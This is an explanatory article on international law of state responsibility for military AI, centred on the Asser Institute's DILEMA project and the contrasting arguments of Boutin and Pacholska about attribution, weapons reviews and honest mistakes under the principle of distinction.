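# State responsibility for military AI: the DILEMA project's research and the accountability debate

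## The DILEMA project and the law of state responsibility

When a military artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to the unlawful killing of civilians, it is often unclear who is responsible. The soldier may have had only seconds to approve a target that the software proposed, the programmers may have finished their work years earlier, and the software cannot be put on trial. Two international lawyers at the Asser Institute, a research institute in The Hague, examined instead the responsibility of the state that uses the system. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that a state is responsible for the human decisions behind a system, including the decisions to develop, buy and deploy it, where those decisions contributed to a violation. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska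 (2022) argues that the state is responsible through the commander who authorised the weapon's use, but only if the attack broke the law of armed conflict. An attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake may not break that law.

Much of the public debate concerns autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armies also use decision-support systems, which suggest targets or actions to a person who formally decides. In the US Army's Project Convergence, one of Boutin's examples, drones feed reconnaissance data to algorithms that rank possible targets, match them to weapons and pass the result to fire control. A human operator still has to approve, though Boutin doubts that approval at such speed is always meaningful.

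### The project and its people

The Asser Institute's project *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)* ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 December 2024, led by Boutin and funded by the Dutch Research Council (NWO). It aimed to ensure that technologies meant to assist military decisions do not in practice replace the critical judgement of the people who make those decisions. When the project started, the institute divided the work into three questions: why human involvement is essential, where in military activity it matters most, and how engineers can keep systems within legal and ethical limits. The unusual mix of partners included the Dutch Ministry of Defence, NATO's Office of Legal Affairs, the arms manufacturer Thales Nederland and the peace organisation PAX.

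By January 2023 the team had grown to include a philosopher of technology and a computer scientist alongside four lawyers. All six signed the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, which made ten recommendations to policy-makers. They argued that "meaningful human control", the central phrase in the diplomatic debate on AWS, was too simple to describe how people and AI systems influence each other. They preferred the term "human agency", meaning how people perceive a situation, reason about it, set goals and decide. One of the ten recommendations concerns responsibility, which the signatories valued both as a way to allocate blame after harm and as a reason for states to get the design right beforehand.

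State responsibility, the body of rules on when a state, rather than a person, answers for a breach of international law, was therefore one of several strands of DILEMA. Boutin was interested in the subject before the project began. The Gerda Henkel Foundation had funded earlier research on it in 2018 and 2019, and Boutin acknowledges both grants in the article.

Pacholska joined the team as a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Fellow with a separate European Union grant. *Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice*, a summary in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, covers that project from September 2021 to August 2024. Pacholska asked whether military AI raises legal problems unlike those of other advanced weapons, who can bear international responsibility for the harm, and how to put that responsibility into effect. Pacholska concluded that the "accountability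 gap", meaning harm for which nobody can be held responsible, does not exist once the harm counts as a violation of the law. Strictly speaking, the article on distinction came out of the EU grant rather than DILEMA, though Pacholska thanks the DILEMA team for the discussions that turned a raw idea into a finished article.

DILEMA has ended, but research on the legal question continues. The Asser Institute scheduled one of the project's last workshops, on rules of engagement for military AI, for 6 and 7 November 2024. By then, Pacholska had been invited to the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, a multi-year initiative that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research leads in partnership with Microsoft. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies the law of state responsibility to the use of AI in Gaza and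 Ukraine.

### How a state comes to answer

Those rules are the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (ARSIWA). The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, adopted them after decades of work. They are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as a statement of customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them whether or not they have signed anything.

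Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is both attributable to it and in breach of one of its international obligations. Attribution treats the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of the state, which is necessary because a state cannot act by itself. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state acts only where a person or group acts or fails to act. There was little reason to examine that requirement closely before machines began to select targets.

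Suppose a soldier, without using any AI, shells a village full of civilians against orders. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, meaning a person or body that forms part of the state, is an act of that state, and an army is such an organ. Under Article 7, this remains true when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided that it acts in its official capacity. The government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by showing that the soldier disobeyed an order. The law may be even stricter for armed forces, since the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers a state strictly responsible for all acts of their members.

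If the shells came from a militia instead, Article 8 would apply, and the conduct would be attributable to the state only if the militia acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. How much control this requires is disputed. In a 1986 case about American support for the Nicaraguan contras, the International Court of Justice held that general dependence and support were not enough. The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control", which includes helping to plan and supervise military operations. Zigane favours the tribunal's test for armed groups that use AI, because opaque software makes it very hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. That may be so, but the Commission had already pointed out that the tribunal was deciding which rules governed the conflict, not whether a state was responsible. A claimant who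 relied on the easier test would have to answer that objection.

A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again (Article 30). It must also make full reparation for the injury (Article 31) by restoring what it can, paying compensation for financial loss, or giving satisfaction, for example through a formal apology. The duty not to repeat the act matters for software because one faulty model may be running in many places at once.

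The injured state can demand all this, and so can any other state if the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole. Zigane places the fundamental rules of armed conflict in that class and concludes that uninjured states may act on their own to end violations, for instance by suspending arms exports. But the Commission found no clearly recognised right of uninjured states to take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise breach their own obligations, and left the question open. A state with no duty to sell weapons can stop selling them without such a right, so the disagreement matters mainly for harsher measures. The Articles do not regulate claims by the victims themselves, so whether the villagers can sue depends on the rule the state has broken.

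International lawyers distinguish primary rules, which set out a state's obligations, from secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for a breach and what follows. The ban on attacking the villagers is a primary rule. Secondary rules attribute the soldier's act to the state and require the state to repair the damage. ARSIWA contain almost exclusively secondary rules, so they don't determine whether a given attack was unlawful. The distinction matters for AI because an argument that responsibility fails may concern either kind of rule. Boutin sees the main difficulty in attribution, while Pacholska sees the problem in the primary rules.

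### What the law requires of an attacker

The relevant primary rules belong to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Henckaerts, in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, gives a numbered list of these rules based on a study of state practice. The first is the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct attacks only at combatants. Similarly, the only objects they may attack are military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. A system that identifies fighters by their behaviour must therefore track whether a civilian is currently protected, which can change from one hour to the next.

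IHL also requires precautions. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, choose means and methods of attack with a view to sparing civilians, and do everything feasible to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. These are duties of effort that depend on what is feasible, so a commander with two minutes and one sensor may meet them with less checking than a commander who has a day.

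A civilian death therefore does not in itself prove a violation. IHL permits incidental civilian losses in an attack on a military target, as long as the attacker could not expect them to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The soldier who deliberately shelled the village broke the principle of distinction. The case is harder if the soldier shelled it after careful checks, sincerely believing that only enemy troops were there. Legal scholars had seldom examined this kind of case before Pacholska did.

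### The state and the soldier

The same shelling may also be a war crime, for which the soldier personally can go to prison. The war crime of attacking civilians means intentionally directing an attack against them, so a prosecutor must prove the soldier's intention. Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order, but only if they knew or had reason to know what their subordinates were doing and failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

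State responsibility does not generally require proof of intent. The International Law Commission wrote that "it is only the act of a State that matters", unless the primary rule itself contains a mental element, as the ban on genocide does. An operator who trusts a system's mistaken label and approves a strike on a family may have intended only to hit an enemy position. A war crimes charge would probably fail, but the lack of intent would not by itself defeat a claim against the state. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether the principle of distinction includes an element of intent.

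State and individual responsibility do not exclude each other. Article 58 of ARSIWA leaves individual responsibility unaffected, and both Boutin and Pacholska treat the two as concurrent. Convicting an operator punishes that person but does not compensate a victim's family or withdraw the software from service, while compensation paid by the state does not punish anyone.

### Where the idea of a gap came from

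The worry that AI might leave nobody to blame began outside the military. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias started from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. In both cases responsibility rests on control. A machine that learns disrupts this arrangement because it keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory, and neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

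Matthias's examples were a Mars rover that learns to judge terrain and drives into a hole, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, and a toy robot dog that discovers galloping and knocks down a child. He argued that errors are part of how systems learn by trial and error, so a better engineer would not have removed them. Society would have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap. He discussed moral and legal responsibility together and looked for a person who could justly be blamed, but he also observed that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost through taxes and insurance, which is fairly similar to making a state pay.

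Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would ordinarily be a war crime, and considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine. He reasoned that the more autonomous the weapon is, the weaker the case for blaming those who designed it or ordered its use. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument. A machine cannot be punished, and an officer held responsible for it will sometimes answer for actions he or she could not control. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong. His argument depends on finding one agent who deserves punishment for the killing, and he did not include the state among the candidates.

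Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic brought the idea into the campaign against AWS in 2015 with a report subtitled *The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots*. Yet even they accepted that responsibility for the acts of such weapons "could be assigned relatively easily to the user state". Pacholska quotes this line and objects that they asserted it without arguing for it. Other scholars who had touched on the question disagreed with each other. Some held that a state could not be responsible for a fully autonomous machine without direct and effective control over its conduct, while others saw no difficulty, often without working through the rules.

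States have since endorsed the general principle. In 2022 the group of governmental experts that discusses AWS at the United Nations affirmed that every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its responsibility, including acts that involve these weapons. This leaves open when the use of an AI system counts as an internationally wrongful act. Boutin and Pacholska both try to answer that question, but they disagree on the first step, attribution. Pacholska considers attribution simple under existing law because the commander's conduct is attributable to the state. Boutin thinks this assumes what has to be shown, that there is still human conduct to attribute when the operator had no real influence over what the machine did.

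## Boutin: the state answers for the decisions behind the system

Boutin's article appeared online in November 2022 and in print in 2023. Its argument starts from the rule that a state acts only when someone acts or fails to act. Boutin takes this to mean a human being, because ARSIWA and its official commentary refer to "persons", "individuals" and "human beings", and the groups and entities they also mention consist of people.

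Boutin adds that the person's conduct must have caused or contributed to the breach. This is clear when a soldier fires a shell, but less clear when an operator formally supervises a machine and has no meaningful way to change what it does. Boutin cautiously argues ("it can be argued") that there may then be no conduct by the operator to attribute to the state. This is the most debatable step in the article. If a weapon cannot fire without the operator's approval, the operator could have refused, and the approval helped to cause the strike in the ordinary sense. Boutin does not say how large a contribution has to be.

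Rebecca Crootof, Robin Geiß and Human Rights Watch, among others, took the simpler view that soldiers' conduct is the state's conduct, with or without AI. Boutin replies that this rule applies only once someone has acted. Some writers thought attribution might fail altogether. Boutin answers that people still chose to develop the system, buy it and deploy it. An official who deploys a system without checking its reliability can contribute directly to unlawful deaths.

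Boutin is closer to Geiß than this suggests, and cites the same page of Geiß's work to support the point that the decision to deploy matters. In practice, Boutin's view can require more evidence than the simple view, under which a claimant shows that soldiers carried out the strike. If the operator had no real influence, the claimant must also show who approved the system and how that decision contributed to the breach. That may take purchase files and test reports that armies keep secret.

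### From direct control to air defence

Boutin applies the argument to four kinds of system. The easiest case is a system that an operator genuinely controls, such as software that highlights objects for a soldier who can also see the scene directly. If the soldier shoots and kills a civilian, the soldier's own conduct contributed to the death and is attributable to the state under Article 4.

Air defence systems in automatic mode are different because they run on their own once someone has switched them on. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes how Israel's Iron Dome identifies incoming projectiles, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, works out when an interception is safe given the falling debris, and launches an interceptor. Operators of such systems may be able to abort an attack, but they have so little time and information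 that Boutin considers the override meaningless as a basis for attribution.

The relevant conduct is the decision to activate the system and the choice of limits within which it may fire. If a battery in automatic mode shot down an airliner, an inquiry would examine the officers' decision to switch it to that mode near a civilian flight path. The officers are state organs, as are the ministers or officials above them.

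### When the operator only approves

Decision-support systems fall between these cases. Buchan, relying on press reports, describes how Israel used Lavender in Gaza. The software combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. Analysts check whether each person is a lawful target and pass their recommendations to senior intelligence officers, who make the final choice. Other officers decide when, where and with what weapon to attack.

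Suppose a system of this kind marks a man as a fighter because his phone once belonged to one, and a strike kills him and his family. If the analyst had an hour and access to the underlying intelligence, and overlooked a record showing that the phone had changed hands, that omission contributed to the deaths. If the analyst had a few seconds and saw only a name and a score, Boutin would look to the people who adopted the system and decided how the army would use it. They could ask about its error rate, set the score at which a name became a target, and give the analysts more time. Either way, Article 4 attributes the conduct to the state.

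Boutin's doubts about the operator rest partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The software processes more data than a person can follow, so the people who formally approve its recommendations cannot properly evaluate them and tend to accept them. Over-reliance can also lead to inaction when an operator misses a danger because the system raised no alarm.

Recent experiments found less of this than much of the legal literature assumes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, they switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation in 3.9%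 of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, compared with 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. When the algorithm was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with two colleagues. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and more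 detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limits.

Neither experiment recreates weeks of work with a system that is nearly always right, which may be when people stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. Distrust can also be deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner.

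The results of this research matter little for attribution. Where operators exercise judgement, their conduct is attributable to the state, and where they don't, Boutin relies on the conduct of those who put them in that position. Kahn and colleagues also note that an army might instruct personnel, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The excessive trust would then result from a decision higher up rather than from the operator's psychology. They think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If that is right, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of threshold, which fits Boutin's argument well.

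### A machine as an agent of the state

The last kind of system is a hypothetical independent AI, perhaps even a sentient one, that develops beyond human control. Boutin concedes that its link to any human decision might be too weak for attribution. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that wrongful conduct involving AI can always be traced to human choices, unless that claim covers only the kinds of systems that exist now.

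A lawyer could still argue that the state is responsible because the machine itself is the state's agent. Article 8 would then cover the machine much as it covers a militia, and Article 7 might apply if the machine disobeyed instructions. This would solve the attribution problem, but it requires accepting that a machine can be an agent, which supports the idea that AI systems could have moral agency or legal personality. Boutin finds that idea highly debatable and would rather preserve the role of humans in military decisions. Pacholska is more willing to treat such a machine as a state agent.

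Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap "as far as state responsibility is concerned". Individual responsibility and whether a particular attack broke the law are separate questions.

### Responsibility before anyone is harmed

A state can breach an obligation without injuring anyone, so Boutin examines what states do in the years before a system reaches the battlefield. Conduct at that stage is easy to attribute to the state, because a defence ministry that develops or buys software is a state organ. The argument holds only if an obligation already applies at that point.

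Boutin finds a duty to prevent violations in Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which obliges states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. States must, for example, train their soldiers in IHL. Boutin argues that they must likewise design and train algorithms in line with IHL, and not adopt systems that cannot comply. Human rights treaties impose similar duties, which can cover products that companies first developed for civilian customers.

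Boutin argues for compliance-by-design, a duty to build the state's legal obligations into a system from the outset. A ministry that accepted a target-recognition model without testing it on ambulances could be in breach on the day it accepted the model, even if the army never hit an ambulance. This duty would be hard to enforce, because before a strike there are no victims to complain and other governments are unlikely to know which tests the ministry skipped.

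Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already imposes a more specific duty. A state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Governments and scholars usually call this a weapons review, a name that seems to exclude software that only makes suggestions.

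Klonowska (2022), a DILEMA researcher, argues that it does not. The drafters left the three terms undefined so that states could not escape review by relabelling their equipment. Many states already review some cyber tools, which look nothing like traditional weapons. In the chapter *Article 36* (2022), Klonowska proposes four conditions that together make a review necessary. The item must pose a challenge to the application of IHL, be integral to military decision-making, significantly affect operations, and contribute to critical offensive capabilities.

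Klonowska's example is facial recognition software that compares people in drone footage with photographs of suspected terrorists. If it tends to misidentify certain women, soldiers who act on its matches may attack the wrong people, even though the software itself doesn't fire weapons. Under these conditions, the army would have to review the software before using it in targeting.

Buchan reaches a similar conclusion about Lavender and Gospel, a related Israeli system that suggests buildings and other structures as targets. Buchan regards both as means of warfare because they inform targeting, even though people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not need a review.

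In practice the duty is weak. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews, usually in secret. Israel and the United States are not parties. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it to, so a targeting aid that the Pentagon does not count as part of a weapon could escape review. Israel praises legal reviews but has not accepted a customary duty to conduct them.

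Buchan therefore falls back, as Boutin does, on the duty to ensure respect for IHL, which also binds these two states. This duty requires a review before an army fields a system. The review is narrower than the one Article 36 requires, because it does not apply throughout development and needs to consider only IHL.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that engineers constantly change the data, models and interfaces of these systems, and that armies usually cannot test the updated versions adequately. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, and rejects the view that AI systems need continuous review. That works for Buchan's example of a lighter drone, but it is harder to apply to a retrained model, because nobody may know whether the change was material until someone tests it.

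### Rules that do not fit into code

One objection to compliance-by-design is that programmers cannot write distinction and proportionality into software. A program can count the people in a building, but weighing their lives against a military advantage takes judgement about the particular situation. Taylor Woodcock, another researcher at the institute, concluded that decision-support systems cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires (Asser Institute, 2023).

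Boutin accepts that it may not be possible to express these principles in code, but does not think this releases the state from its duty. If a system cannot comply with a rule, the state must halt its development or redesign it with enough human involvement to ensure compliance. A state that carried on after tests had shown compliance to be impossible would be responsible for a failure of diligence.

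Buchan's account of legal reviews suggests that a redesign might involve reviewers restricting a system to defensive use or to stable and predictable surroundings, or requiring direct human control throughout. If none of these measures was enough, the army could not deploy the system. Compliance-by-design therefore doesn't depend on turning IHL into a program, since the design also includes the people and the limits on use.

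Bruun and Goussac (2026) argue in *Collaboration without over-reliance* that no design can guarantee lawful use, because compliance also depends on where and how an army uses the system and whether its personnel understand the system's limits. An army could take a targeting aid that was well designed for open terrain and use it in a crowded city. This does not refute Boutin, who treats responsibility for use separately, but it weakens any government's claim that good design proves an attack was lawful.

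The duty to stop is also hard to apply in practice, because it applies once someone has shown that a system cannot comply, and developers can nearly always say that the next version will. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners and finds that the promise of gradual improvement can obscure a system's inherent shortcomings. Without an agreed standard for failure, a ministry could continue with a flawed system for years. Boutin acknowledges that states still need technical protocols for testing and certification. The duty also requires only diligence, so a state that tested carefully and still missed a flaw would not have breached it. Boutin mentions strict liability as a possible alternative, but it would need new rules.

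### Buying from companies

A state that buys a system must verify that its designers worked in line with the state's obligations. Boutin rules out trade secrecy, technical complexity and wilful blindness as excuses. The state must seek information from the supplier and test the system for compliance with IHL.

Bruun and Goussac explain why states cannot rely on a supplier's assurances alone. Companies choose the training data and the threshold at which software classifies something as a target, and both choices affect whether an army can use the product lawfully. Yet the two researchers found few signs of IHL expertise on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Palantir, Anduril, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. They recommend that states test products independently and require suppliers by contract to disclose legally relevant information.

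### Answering for partners and exports

States also fight in coalitions and sell weapons to each other. Boutin uses "derived responsibility" for cases in which a state fails in its own duties concerning the conduct of another state or a private actor. The state is responsible for that failure rather than for the other party's act itself.

A coalition member might supply AI-generated target suggestions on the understanding that its partner will verify them, and the partner might then strike without adequate checks and kill civilians. Under Article 16 of ARSIWA, the supplier is responsible only if it knowingly aided the violation. A single mistake would hardly show that, but if the supplier learns of repeated mistakes and continues to send suggestions, it may be responsible. The threshold is lower under Common Article 1, where it can be enough that the supplier should have known. Boutin writes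 that this article "arguably" also requires states to try to make their partners comply.

A state at peace may also be responsible if it knowingly exports targeting or surveillance software to a government that uses it for violations. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 prohibits its parties from authorising a transfer of weapons, parts or components if they know that the buyer would use them in war crimes. In other cases, the exporting state must first assess the risk of serious violations. Boutin thinks the treaty arguably covers AI that can be used in weapon systems. This reading would leave out much general-purpose software, which may reach an army as an ordinary commercial product.

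### The duty to regulate companies

States must also take reasonable steps to stop private companies from violating human rights. Boutin argues that for AI, this means setting clear legal standards that apply during design and development, supported by testing and certification. The duty covers companies within a state's jurisdiction, such as those based on its territory, even if they operate in many countries.

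It is less clear how far this protects people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights judgment that Boutin quotes is about protecting individuals within a state's own jurisdiction. A family in a foreign war zone may well be outside the jurisdiction of the country where the software company has its offices.

Companies have since become more closely involved in the fighting. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) notes that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers during use. Armies without enough technical knowledge may also depend on the suppliers' advice. A supplier's engineers could therefore adjust a targeting system during a war, long after its legal review.

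Finabel (2026), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, found no binding legislation on the use of AI in conflict, either in the EU or internationally. The general rules of IHL still apply, but they primarily bind states, and Bruun and Goussac observe that the responsibilities of industry remain undefined. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, Khotcholava (2026) of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research calls a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour vital for states. Boutin's argument requires more than good industry practice. A government may already be in breach of its human rights obligations if it has not taken reasonable steps to introduce legislation that is necessary to prevent violations.

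Boutin assumes that governments will restrain companies, but in 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict how the US government used its Claude models. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for autonomous weapons, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam during the dispute that it showed AI companies did not know clearly how the military would use their systems or what safeguards it was imposing.

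## Pacholska: when an attack using AI hits civilians by mistake

Pacholska's article, published online in December 2022 and in print in March 2023, analyses a hypothetical attack. State Alpha is fighting Beta, an armed group under another state's control, on foreign territory. A close-in weapon system guards Alpha's base near the front line. Armed forces already use such systems to shoot down missiles and shells, but this one can also fire at people. It identifies threats by checking whether a person is carrying a weapon, is within a set perimeter and shows signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or avoiding roads. It excludes anyone in an allied uniform.

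One evening Beta attacks a village a few kilometres away. Villagers flee through the fields in the dark, carrying machetes to defend themselves against Beta's fighters. The system flags them as a possible target. The commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming.

In Variant I, the commander asks human sentries to look at the group. They confirm that it seems hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In Variant II, the base has a fully autonomous weapon system (FAWS), which fires without any confirmation. Pacholska uses "FAWS" for a hypothetical weapon that could change its own rules of operation beyond a preset framework. Existing systems, by contrast, compare what their sensors detect with a library of human-defined target patterns.

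In both variants the villagers themselves are the target, so Alpha cannot rely on the rules on incidental harm. It has to be shown that Alpha broke the principle of distinction.

### Whether an honest mistake breaks the law

Lawyers seldom have to answer this question, because armies that attack civilians by mistake have often failed to check the target properly. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. Pacholska cites the US military's investigation to show that failing to check a target properly commonly counts as a breach of the rules on both precautions and distinction.

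Variant I is harder because Pacholska assumes that the commander took every feasible precaution. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic calls this an honest and reasonable mistake. Hathaway and Khan (2024) explain in *"Mistakes" in War* that he contrasts it with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Relying on an outdated map, the crew believed they were attacking a Yugoslav military procurement office. Milanovic considers that mistake honest but probably unreasonable, since feasible checks would have revealed it.

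Some scholars read distinction as an objective rule, which an army breaks whenever it makes civilians the object of an attack. The text of Additional Protocol I supports this reading. Its basic prohibition does not mention the attacker's state of mind, whereas Article 85(3), which lists the grave breaches that count as war crimes, covers only acts "committed wilfully". If the drafters had meant the basic rule to require intent, they could have included "wilfully" there too.

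Gaeta and Bo, in their *Introduction* to a special issue of the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, also favour the objective reading. The prohibition has express exceptions, such as the one for civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, but none for mistakes. ARSIWA also do not include error among the circumstances that excuse a breach. Abhimanyu Jain, another contributor to the issue, disagrees and argues from international practice that honest and reasonable mistakes do not violate the prohibition.

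Pacholska also takes this side, arguing that directing an attack against civilians implies some intent to attack them, and that a mistake about who they are can negate that intent. Two rulings support this view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found that the evidence did not suggest "an intention by Eritrea to target Ethiopian civilians" or other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the High Court in London, ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, said that the principle of distinction "prohibits intentional attacks against civilians".

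Pacholska gives more weight to the Claims Commission because it had the rare task of deciding whether states were responsible for violations of IHL. But its ruling does not settle Variant I. The Commission mentioned deliberate targeting only as one example of unlawful conduct, and the passage Pacholska quotes does not concern soldiers who aimed at civilians they believed were fighters. The High Court's remark may not have been necessary to its decision. On appeal, the judges explained that the main dispute was over what counts as a "serious" violation.

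The positions of three states also support Pacholska's argument, though to different degrees. Israel wrote in 2009 that a commander's intent is critical when reviewing compliance with distinction. Under New Zealand's military manual, a decision is lawful if the commander honestly believed that the place was a military target, even if it turns out to be civilian. The US manual requires commanders to judge in good faith on the information available at the time. The two manuals show that New Zealand and the US would excuse some mistakes, but not necessarily that distinction requires intent, because a rule that required commanders only to act reasonably would also excuse a careful commander.

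Pacholska rejects a popular argument for the same position. States often compensate victims of mistaken attacks *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting legal responsibility, and Milanovic takes this as a sign that they do not regard such mistakes as violations. But the United States also paid the Kunduz victims *ex gratia*, although many considered that attack an obvious violation, so this form of payment proves little about whether a state regards an attack as lawful.

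An older precedent also supports judging commanders by what they knew. In the *Hostages* case of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg held that General Lothar Rendulic might have misjudged the military situation but had committed no crime, because the facts as they appeared at the time could honestly justify his decision. Pacholska acknowledges that this principle may not apply outside criminal law, and so concludes only that it is "defensible" to say that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate distinction.

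### What this means for the villagers

If Pacholska is right, Alpha committed no breach in Variant I and so bears no responsibility for the attack. Pacholska accepts that this is a responsibility gap, but attributes it to IHL rather than AI. The result would be the same if the sentries had raised the alarm without any software, because it depends on whether the commander met the duty to verify the target.

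The survivors would have no right to reparation on this basis, and Alpha would have no duty to offer guarantees that such an attack will not happen again. Alpha could still pay them *ex gratia*, but it would decide whether to pay and how much. The survivors might be better off if the law treated the mistake as an excuse for a breach, because Article 27 of ARSIWA leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must still compensate for material loss. Article 27 does not help them if there was no breach in the first place.

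Much therefore depends on the assumption that the commander could do nothing more. A court might ask whether the warnings were in a language the villagers understood, or whether anyone at the base knew that Beta had just attacked their village. It might also examine the choice of indicators. Frightened civilians may well avoid roads and fail to respond to lights and loudspeakers, so the system could mistake their flight for hostile intent.

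By Boutin's argument, Alpha may have breached its duties earlier, when it designed, bought or tested the system, even if the commander's mistake was reasonable. Pacholska deliberately leaves those duties to other authors. The gap in Variant I therefore concerns only responsibility for the attack itself, and the villagers might still have a case based on the earlier duties.

Repeated mistakes are also harder to defend as reasonable. Hathaway and Khan studied more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. They found recurring problems, including misidentified targets and failures to detect civilians. They argue that the law should emphasise states' duty to correct systems that keep producing such errors. They ask whether armies would have a similar duty to detect and fix AI's errors, but they do not address responsibility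 for AI.

If Alpha's system flagged another group of refugees a week later, the commander would have a reason to doubt it. Yet *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), an article on criminal liability, argues that the unpredictability of modern AI can allow users to remain ignorant of the risks to civilians even after an earlier incident. An army could dismiss the first error as a freak event. The reasonable-mistake exception would then reward the army for not investigating, unless the law treated the failure to investigate as unreasonable in itself.

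The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale raise a related moral objection in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*. They argue that calling drone killings of civilians "honest errors" unjustifiably excuses the people involved. Their argument is a reason to examine claims that a mistake was honest carefully, though IHL may still contain an exception for mistakes.

### When the weapon fires alone

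In Variant II, Pacholska finds that Alpha breached both the duty to take precautions and the principle of distinction, because it clearly did not do everything feasible to verify the target. Sentries could have looked at the villagers, but nobody asked them to.

The wrongful act is the commander's decision to use the FAWS. IHL places its duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, and a commander who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets cannot meet them. The decision is attributable to Alpha because the commander is one of its organs, even though the weapon operates independently.

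This argument is harder to defend if the machine verifies targets better than sentries would. In Variant I, the sentries looked at the villagers and still misidentified them. It seems odd for Alpha's responsibility in Variant II to depend on a check that might not have prevented the deaths.

A weaker check can still be useful in addition to a stronger one. Suppose the machine mistakes one group of civilians in twenty for attackers, and sentries mistake one in ten. If their errors are independent and the commander fires only when both agree, the combined rate falls to one in 200. A commander who has time to ask the sentries should therefore usually do so. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because sentries who know the machine has raised an alarm may be more inclined to see a threat, and because darkness can cause errors in both.

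This answer fails when there is no time for a second check, or when human checks would make the result worse. In those cases, using a weapon with a proven record in the same conditions might satisfy the duty of precaution. If it did, the mistaken attack would be legally similar to Variant I, and Alpha would not be responsible even though no human had confirmed the target. The lack of a human in the final decision can't by itself establish a breach.

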